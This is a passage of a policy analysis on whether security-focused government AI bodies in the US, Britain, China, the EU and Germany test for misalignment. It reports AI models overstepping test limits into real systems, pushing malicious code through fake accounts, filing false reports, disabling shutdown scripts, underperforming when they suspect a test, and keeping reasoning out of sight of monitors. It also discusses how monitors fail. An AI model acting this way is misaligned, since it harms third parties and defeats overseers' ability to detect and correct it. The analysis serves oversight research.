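The October practices do not change the classified cyber benchmark or the threshold for review. A developer could adopt all ten practices without giving the government any new chance to test its model for deception, and a model that is bad at hacking would still be released without review.

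### One clear step up the scale

US guidance has mentioned alignment failures since the spring, which is the first of the five degrees of coverage. The October document added the second, a defined incident category. Government evaluators have not announced routine propensity evaluations, and the guidance creates no binding duty and gives no agency the power to delay or bar a release.

Even the second degree is only partly complete. The definition covers agents that overstep their permissions very well, but it covers deception only when it undermines oversight, and unintended goals only once an agent acts on them. So a developer could accurately report no control incidents while training a model that lies whenever lying earns a better score.

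The next planned steps are modest. NIST's November 2 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists work such as updating the agency's cybersecurity incident guidelines, exploring new resources for model developers, improving information sharing and clarifying who is responsible for what. These steps would improve how incidents are handled after they begin, which is different from a government test for deception before a model's release.

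### Would another agency have done the same?

Supporters of the foothold thesis can argue that the response depended on existing cybersecurity work. The agencies published their practices 87 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for a joint federal document on a new kind of incident. They did this partly by building on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response guide, which many companies already use. The NSA and CISA also had experience investigating intrusions. An agency starting from nothing would have had to work out what evidence to keep, when to shut systems down and whom to notify.

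Hacking tests also revealed the problem. The companies were measuring what their models could do, and OpenAI also learned something about what its models tended to do. The foothold thesis predicts this kind of spillover. But the companies ran these tests themselves, so the incidents are weaker evidence about what government reviewers would notice.

The opposing explanation is that some part of the government was bound to respond after four companies' models had entered strangers' computers. The FTC, which has no specific cybersecurity mandate, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic the same summer, and the White House set up its own task force. Washington would very likely have responded to the Hugging Face incident even if Trump had never signed the cyber order.

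Each agency responded according to its own job, though. The FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of the incidents, while the security agencies wrote mostly about containment. The agencies' charters may have affected what the government did more than whether it acted. An agency responsible for product safety might have asked whether the models were fit to release, even if their sandboxes were secure.

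Both explanations also have to account for work that began before the incidents were public. On May 14, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems, with "AI as the object", and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, with "AI as the subject". Examples in the second category included reward hacking and specification gaming. NIST's computing laboratory and the Commerce testing centre planned separate work on each category. The two categories are very close to the contrast between target and source in the October footnote.

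The slides are evidence that the incidents alone did not produce the new category, because officials had already drawn the main distinction. The cyber review probably contributed little either, since Trump signed the order that created it on June 2, nearly three weeks after the workshop. The instruction came from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to help include AI in existing incident response practices. The plan described this partly as work with the cybersecurity industry, so a cybersecurity remit did help. That remit belonged to NIST, a standards agency that writes guidance for everyone, rather than to the NSA officials who measure hacking skill.

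The incidents probably explain the timing and the choice of subject. In May the planned work on malfunctions covered harm to national security and public safety, with examples that included hallucinations and chatbots that encourage users' delusions. By October the agencies had written about a narrower subject, agents that escape an operator's control during training and testing. But they had also dropped the requirement that an incident cause harm, so the new category is wider in one respect. Without the breakouts, a slower process might have produced broader guidance on malfunctions, or nothing before the end of 2026.

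On this evidence, oversight widened, but the review under Executive Order 14409 had little to do with it. The foothold thesis would be better supported if NIST completed its broader work on malfunctions and the agencies then used it to investigate a case like Model C's false reports, which involved no intrusion to attract a security team. NIST's November bulletin still mentions harm from "malfunction, or unintended actions", so NIST has not dropped that work.

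## Do security-framed AI bodies in other countries study misalignment?

A British government body with "security" in its name had helped to fund more than 60 alignment research projects before American agencies defined a category for uninstructed actions by AI agents. By then, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee had also published a framework that lists models deceiving their testers as a risk. Both examples seem to support the foothold thesis, although neither body started with a remit as narrow as the American cyber review's.

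### Britain changes a name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people with bad intentions. He had also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and told the institute to test models from any country.

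The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said other parts of his department were handling. He insisted the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Critics saw a turn away from safety and towards national security, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology.

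Kyle's letter still addressed misalignment. Near the end, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country must not ignore this. The passage is short and follows a long list of security partners, including the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. But it gave the institute's staff a minister's written support for studying alignment. Four months later, Lutnick's statement on the renamed American centre contained nothing similar.

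### Alignment work after the renaming

The clearest new work is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the institute launched in July 2025. It began with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government justified it partly on economic grounds, arguing that lack of trust is one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. By February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

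The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two research goals for the project. The first is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. This is AI control, the approach behind most of the American guidance of October 2026. The second is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The American guidance barely covers this goal.

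The institute describes the dangerous actions as ones that pose risks to "our collective security", so even here alignment has to be framed as a security issue. A strict reading would exclude Model C, whose false reports affect one hospital supplier. The wording may not matter much for research, because a method that makes models more honest about weapons would probably help with hospital software too. It would matter more if officials used the same phrase to decide which models to test.

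Some of the £27 million is private money, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and government bodies in Canada and Australia as backers. Some of these companies build the models that the institute tests. Relying on their goodwill can help the programme grow quickly, but it could become awkward if the institute published a very unfavourable result about a donor.

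The institute also does its own alignment work. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a capability evaluation that tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. Much of that work presumably began before the renaming, which had happened only two months earlier. The research agenda that followed in May included control and alignment alongside hacking, weapons and crime. By September the institute was testing behaviour as well as skill, and Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included results from the institute's alignment tests of the model. The institute has since reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

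These tests bring Britain close to the third degree of coverage, routine testing by government evaluators. The institute, a research body inside the science and technology department, can't go further by itself because it relies on developers for access and has no power to make them fix a problem or delay a release.

The institute has large resources for a body of this kind. According to the project's website, it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The website describes the institute's funding only as "substantial", so it is hard to say what share goes to alignment. The grants may not continue at the same level. The institute at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it planned other academic grants.

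### Did anything widen?

The British case has a weakness as evidence for the foothold thesis, because the institute's remit was broader than security from the start. When the government launched it in November 2023, its stated purpose was to explore all the risks of advanced AI, from bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million and recruited people who already worked on these problems. Geoffrey Irving, now the chief scientist, helped develop one of the best-known proposals for supervising advanced AI while at OpenAI in 2018. He joined the institute about a year before it changed its name.

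The British case may therefore show only that an institute can keep a broad remit under a narrow name. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said something close to this at the time, insisting that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, the new name described what the institute already did, and the alignment grants were the next stage of an existing programme. Wilson's theory that agencies hold on to their founding sense of mission would also predict this continuity. On this reading, staff who cared about alignment in 2024 still cared about it in 2025 but had learned to describe it as security.

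The British case is still a problem for the lock-in thesis and its claim about crowding out, because spending on outside alignment research rose in the year after the institute was renamed. The change did hurt work on bias and free speech, which had become politically awkward subjects. A supporter of the thesis could reply that a new name doesn't bind an institute the way a charter does. Nobody gave the institute a classified hacking threshold or put an intelligence agency in charge of it, and either might have done more damage than the new name.

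The American centre also began with a broad purpose and was renamed in 2025, but it has no known alignment programme of similar size. A broad founding remit alone therefore can't explain the British result. The two bodies also differed in their funding, how many of their specialists stayed, and their ministers' instructions. Kyle asked the institute to keep future risks from the models in mind, while Lutnick asked for "demonstrable risks".

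### China's cybersecurity committee writes about loss of control

TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, and has published three versions of an AI safety framework, each during the annual cybersecurity week in September. Of the bodies discussed here, it is the closest to a cybersecurity agency that later took up misalignment.

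The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which complicates the comparison. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that this double meaning often blurs the line between extreme AI risks and much broader concerns, from network security to politically sensitive content. A Chinese committee in charge of *anquan* doesn't have to argue that a deceptive model falls within its subject, whereas an American cybersecurity agency might.

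TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already covered loss of control, though commentary often treats the second version, from 2025, as the point at which China took it up. The first version's list of risks ends with the possibility that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It classes this as an ethical risk, after discrimination and changes to the social order. Its remedies for ethical risks are filtering training data for discrimination and having emergency controls for AI in important sectors. Neither would do much to find out whether a model was likely to behave this way.

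The 2025 version gave the subject more prominence and proposed some remedies. It added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called a "major leap", according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer describe a new appendix that puts human control first and asks that people keep the final decision at critical stages. The 2025 version also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. China's national computer emergency response team coordinated the drafting, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The remedies look like the work of an emergency response team, since an off switch contains a misbehaving system without explaining or changing its behaviour.

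TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on September 14, 2026, is much more specific about behaviour. It moves the problem from distant ethical worries to flaws in the models themselves, alongside hallucination. Under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations, it warns that models may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models disabling the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performing worse when they noticed a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July.

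The framework lists uninstructed break-ins a second time, under threats to network security. An agent with a legitimate task may cross a boundary and start an attack that nobody asked for, and if the limits on its behaviour are weak, faulty reasoning can lead to real operations. TC260 therefore treats one event as both a security breach and a flaw in the model, much as the American agencies did a month later. The Chinese framework is more explicit about deception, because it names deliberately failing a safety test, while the American definition leaves it arguable whether a model that does this has caused a control incident.

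### Does the Chinese framework oblige anyone to do anything?

In a television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that the third version is guidance, not mandatory law. He expected it to matter anyway, because regulators could measure companies against it. A developer that ignored it would be taking a risk even without breaking a rule, and American companies have been in a similar position since June 2026.

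China's testing arrangements are still incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said in the same report that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. These tests mostly address tampering and misuse. Wang did not mention tests for models that deceive their evaluators, although the new framework lists them.

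But China can turn guidance into rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and that some of the standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within a year. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The first rules to become binding were about controlling content, the concern that has driven most of China's AI rules. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots have had to pass a security assessment, and TC260's requirements for it are mostly about what the chatbot may say.

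That assessment is an obvious place for officials to add a deception test, since developers already have to go through it. Biber's argument about agencies with several goals suggests they might not bother, because officials can count forbidden answers far more easily than they can establish that a model is hiding something. Definitions are another obstacle, since a binding standard would have to define "loss of control." Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature, and noted that the ordinary word can mean either that a machine stops following rules or that people can no longer control it.

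### Europe put it in the law

The European Union's AI Act began as a product safety law, so the EU did not have to extend a security mandate to cover alignment failures. The act's preamble mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" in the same passage as weapons and offensive hacking. The act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This threshold doesn't depend on hacking skill, so Model C would fall under the act if its training run were large enough.

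The code of practice, which explains how to comply, lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changed goals as possible sources. It also includes a model's propensities among the things to examine, separately from its capabilities.

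So far, this has mostly required analysis and paperwork from developers. A company that signs the code has to write a safety framework, set levels of risk that it will not accept, test each model against them and send the EU's AI Office a report before the model goes on sale. For example, a framework that METR (2025) posted in August uses cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation as four primary categories for every model. Most of the leading American developers signed the code in 2025, though Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the act, but can choose another way of showing that it does.

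Under this duty, companies choose their own tests and limits. Their reports to the AI Office are largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has studied deception seriously or merely offered reassurance. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and is not known to have used them over loss of control. Europe has the strongest rules on paper, but Britain's institute, which has no legal powers, has published more research on misalignment.

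### Germany starts with both words

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to set up an AI institute, after a public debate about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the country's banks. According to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, the institute's early aims include both security, meaning protection from cyberattacks, and safety, meaning that models don't become dangerous to humanity.

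The details of Germany's institute are unsettled. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, describe a virtual body that began by borrowing capacity from both the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. Invest in Berlin says that BSI handles the cybersecurity side. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, argues that the choices that matter most are the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

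*AI Security Institute* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes that a German institute test models' capabilities, simulate attacks, study misuse and research emergent abilities that affect security. Nearly all of these tasks concern what models can do. If the government adopted the list unchanged, the institute would have a broader stated aim than the American review but could end up running much the same tests.

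### Staff, legal text and distance from the spies

On the five degrees of coverage, the three older programmes compare as follows.

| Degree of coverage for alignment | Britain | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention in guidance | Yes | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Defined incident category | None known | Named risks with examples, but no formal definition | Partly, for example when a model copies out its own weights |
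| Routine testing by government | Largely, where developers give access | Planned in general terms | Mostly left to developers |
| Binding duty | No | No | Yes |
| Power to delay or bar release | No | Not on these grounds so far | Yes, since August 2026 |

A body's founding staff seem to best explain whether it studies misalignment. Britain hired alignment researchers before it renamed its institute, and they went on to design tests and choose projects to fund. The legal text explains who has to act on the results. Only the EU wrote loss of control into its rules from the beginning, and only the EU has a binding duty. Neither staff nor law can replace the other, because British researchers can't compel a developer to do anything, and a European official who receives a report on deception still needs someone who can judge it.

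Distance from intelligence agencies is a weaker explanation. It fits Britain, where the institute works with security bodies but belongs to a civilian department and publishes much of its research. It also fits the United States, where the NSA leads a classified process. But it fits China badly, because TC260 and the emergency response team belong to the country's security apparatus, and their framework describes deceptive models more plainly than anything the American agencies had published. The NSA itself listed "deceptive behavior" in its April 2026 guidance. Closeness to security agencies may limit what the public can see more than what officials think about.

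These cases can't settle the matter, because there are too few of them and they differ in too many ways. The body with the most alignment researchers also had a broad first remit, a lot of money and a sympathetic minister, so nobody can say what the researchers would have achieved without the rest. The governments also influence one another, so their four decisions provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Kyle relied on an international report that other governments read too, Bitkom modelled its proposal on the British institute, and TC260's examples came from tests at foreign companies.

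None of them matches the American case either, in which a government reviews models only because they are good at hacking. Germany may come closest. If BSI's cybersecurity staff began running propensity evaluations before anyone hired alignment specialists or wrote alignment into a statute, that would be better evidence for the foothold thesis than anything Britain has done.

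## Could a cybersecurity reviewer detect misalignment if asked to?

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did for such tests. In the worst run, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

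The institute came across this while measuring hacking skill, so a cyber review can evidently find an alignment failure by accident. Finding one on purpose takes suitable staff, records and time, and a president would not provide any of these just by adding deception to the American cyber review. Existing security teams could probably catch a model that misbehaves often and openly, but they would have much more trouble with one that misbehaves rarely or behaves well in situations that look like tests.

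### What carries over from security work

Security testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they expect it to fail somewhere its designers didn't look. Alignment testers need the same attitude. They also need a safe place to work, because they have to give a model a realistic chance to do something wrong. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. It tightened internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design before resuming most testing around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, and the NSA could presumably do the same for American testers.

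Incident forensics only partly prepares a reviewer to detect misalignment. A forensic investigator would want to know how the malicious code left the test environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also examined what the model had understood when it acted. The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation, reran it and asked the model about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

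Forensic investigators routinely reconstruct the scene of an incident, but they don't normally compare a model's answers with its actions. An investigator without alignment training might have accepted the model's belief that it was in a simulation as an explanation and closed the case as a containment failure. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

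Forensics also depends on complete records, which even a developer can struggle to assemble. Anthropic's first scan of its hacking tests found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further case as serious. At five minutes per transcript, a person would have needed more than 380 working years to review the flagged ones. Government reviewers could not have done this search without the company's logs.

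Cleared staff are useful because companies can show them secrets, but having a clearance doesn't mean someone can interpret a model's behaviour. People with both qualifications are probably scarce. The White House's new AI task force already faces problems of expertise, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), and CISA has no visible part in the task force.

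### What a reviewer would need from the developer

The company that made a model holds most of the evidence about its tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the processes that produced the current models, and an alignment assessment. An outside tester with only the finished model could reproduce some of the assessment but none of the other evidence.

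Training records show what the developer rewarded, and so where a model may have learned to earn the reward instead of doing the job. Without them, the reviewer has to guess where the weak points are. Logs of internal use matter because developers use models long before releasing them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development.

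Reviewers also need the reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this text can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Paying customers often see only a summary of the traces, so government reviewers would have to ask for the full version.

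Finally, a reviewer needs time, including time after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model's tendencies before deployment, monitoring the model in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A review of up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model covers only the audit.

### How many runs would it take?

Suppose that a fault appears in a share p of a model's runs, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs all miss the fault is

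P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that appears in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a test of 100 runs, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. For a fault that appears in 0.1% of runs, that chance is about 90%. The rarer fault can still do a lot of damage, since it would occur about ten times a day at a company running 10,000 jobs a day.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Chance that 3,000 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of catching it | Runs per day over 30 days |
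|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero | 99 | 4 |
| 1% | 37% | Almost zero | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 74% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

Mythos 5's overstepping would have been easy to detect. It occurred in about 21% of AISI's runs, so even ten runs would have had a 90% chance of including at least one case.

A 30-day window is long enough to run the tests for a 0.1% fault. If each run took six hours, 3,000 runs would take 18,000 hours. Reviewers could finish them in 30 days by running 25 copies of the model around the clock. If the hacking tests left only five days, reviewers would need 150 copies. A government with access to a large data centre could run either number.

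Reading the results is harder. At 20 minutes a log, reading 3,000 logs would take six people a month, and reading the 30,000 needed to find a fault that occurs in 0.01% of runs would take about 60 people a month. Reviewers would therefore need another AI system to sort the logs. If that system wrongly flagged 1% of the clean runs among the 30,000, reviewers would have to read about 300 false alarms to find three real faults, which a small team could manage. But if it detected only half of the real faults, they would need twice as many runs to have the same chance of success.

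Assuming that runs are independent overstates the reviewer's chance of finding a fault. If a model always misbehaves in 3% of situations and never in the others, a hundred runs in different, randomly chosen situations would miss the fault 5% of the time, as before, but a hundred runs of one randomly chosen situation would miss it 97% of the time, because repeating the situation adds no information. AM-Bench's 875 runs per model covered only 35 simulated office jobs, and 35 random situations would miss this fault about a third of the time.

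Variety therefore matters more than the number of runs, and people have to invent the variety. They can do most of this before a model arrives, so the 30-day limit may be less of a problem than it seems. It would matter most for faults that develop slowly. If an agent only starts to drift from its instructions in its sixth week on a project, reviewers won't see this in 30 days, however many copies they run.

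### Models that suspect a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as at work. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests of whether models in a deliberately weakened sandbox would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026). By the formula above, a reviewer would need about seven runs for a 95% chance of catching this behavior in Mythos 5, and about 96 for Mythos 5.2.

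The improvement looks large, but Anthropic cautioned that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI tested a version of the model before release, and in 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it might be under an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

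A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness affects behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 reached the level at which this awareness connects to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these numbers, objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

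That missing estimate makes a big difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of its ordinary jobs but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of test runs, the fault will show up in 1.7% of runs, and 100 runs will miss it about 18% of the time. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the fault will show up in only 0.12%, and 100 runs will miss it 89% of the time. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a reviewer who can't rule it out can't tell whether 100 clean runs provide real reassurance or almost none.

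The July incident led to a disagreement of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in follow-up work, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models detected the test. Comparing a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary work, where it has fewer signs that it is being tested, could help resolve this, but it again requires the developer's logs.

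### Reasoning that leaves less of a trace

Even the reasoning traces are becoming less useful. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and on December 2 it published test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

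One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. The result means that GPT-6 Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning, not that it hides it. If a bad plan were simple enough for the model to form without writing anything down, a monitor that checks the written reasoning would have nothing to read.

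In another experiment, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to do this, the result shows that they can control what they write, but not how often they do so unprompted.

Separate work on cheating gives a better idea of what models do without such instructions. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to complete some task by unintended or unauthorised means. The models often did not mention this in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

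AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If a government spent two years setting up a review around reasoning traces, the traces might have lost much of their value by the time it finished.

### What outside assessors can see

Evaluators who work on alignment have spent 2026 trying to get more access to AI companies. METR's access to Anthropic, for example, differed between two checks. For its preliminary check of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 difficult software tasks through the interface that customers use, and received a small amount of information from the company. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) added a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Both checks were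 mainly about whether the models could automate AI research, so they are better evidence about the terms of access than about alignment.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, is closer to the subject. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The review was based only on the internal version of the report, and an assessor with this kind of access can find flaws in an argument but can't check whether the evidence is accurate.

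On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, and two organisations that specialise in examining what happens inside models, Transluce and Goodfire.

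| Assessors | What they can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR, checking Mythos 5.2 | The model, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the text |
| METR, reviewing the August risk report | The internal report only | Could redact or veto |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

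Anthropic's arrangement seems broader, but it applies to only one organisation, and the company's other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish. OpenAI gives access to four groups with different skills. Neither arrangement is as independent as a bank examination, because a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination.

Inside access can reveal problems that outside testing would not. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They found several gaps in it. They also found that, when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since started to monitor all such runs for its most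 capable models. Examining the monitoring system alone took the researchers three weeks, which is most of a 30-day window.

Government reviewers could get the same access, and companies might trust people with clearances more readily than a nonprofit. But the 2026 framework covers access to models and does not guarantee training records, internal logs or a place to work inside the company. The Commerce Department's centre, CAISSI, could ask for these in its own agreements. Until it does, outside groups with no legal powers will be better placed to find misalignment at Anthropic and OpenAI than the agencies that run the cyber review.

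### Secret criteria and a single judge

The agencies also have weaknesses in how they judge what they find, which more access would not fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. No outsider with the relevant technical expertise can then catch a mistake.

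This criticism probably matters more for alignment than for hacking. A program can check whether a model retrieved a hidden string, so two testers who disagree can run the task again. Whether a model deceived someone often depends on interpretation, as the argument over Mythos 5's simulated victims showed. An agency that writes its own definition of deception, applies it in secret and never has to defend the result could be wrong for years without finding out.

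There is a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, though. If they became public, they could end up in training data, and models would find them easier to recognise. Developers could also train for them specifically. The NSA could keep the scenarios classified and still publish its definitions, its error rates and the number of runs behind each judgement, which would let outsiders check the statistics.

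The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking, while officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Using them would solve the problem of a single judge, but the federation chose them for their record in AI and cybersecurity and their existing work with the security agencies. Although they could confirm that a hacking benchmark was sound, they might miss the same alignment problems as the NSA.

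One of those blind spots could be a habit of looking for outside attackers. People who have spent careers tracing intrusions to foreign governments may look for whoever sent an agent before they consider the agent's own reasons for acting. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as the NSA's choice of network examples when it announced the October guidance. But intelligence agencies also hunt for spies among their own trusted staff, which resembles the search for a misaligned model more than tracking foreign hackers does. Some of their methods would transfer, such as limiting each insider's access and planting bait, but a model has no bank account or travel records to investigate. The record with people is also discouraging, since Robert Hanssen spied on and off for about two decades while working at the FBI before his arrest in 2001.

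### If containment is enough

Some security experts think reviewers don't need to determine a model's goals. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), former senior CISA official Matt Hartman argues that companies can monitor agents' activity, restrict their permissions and detect anomalies. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that the most capable models run only on extremely expensive, specialised machines. He therefore sees no chance of one copying itself to outside machines and running there.

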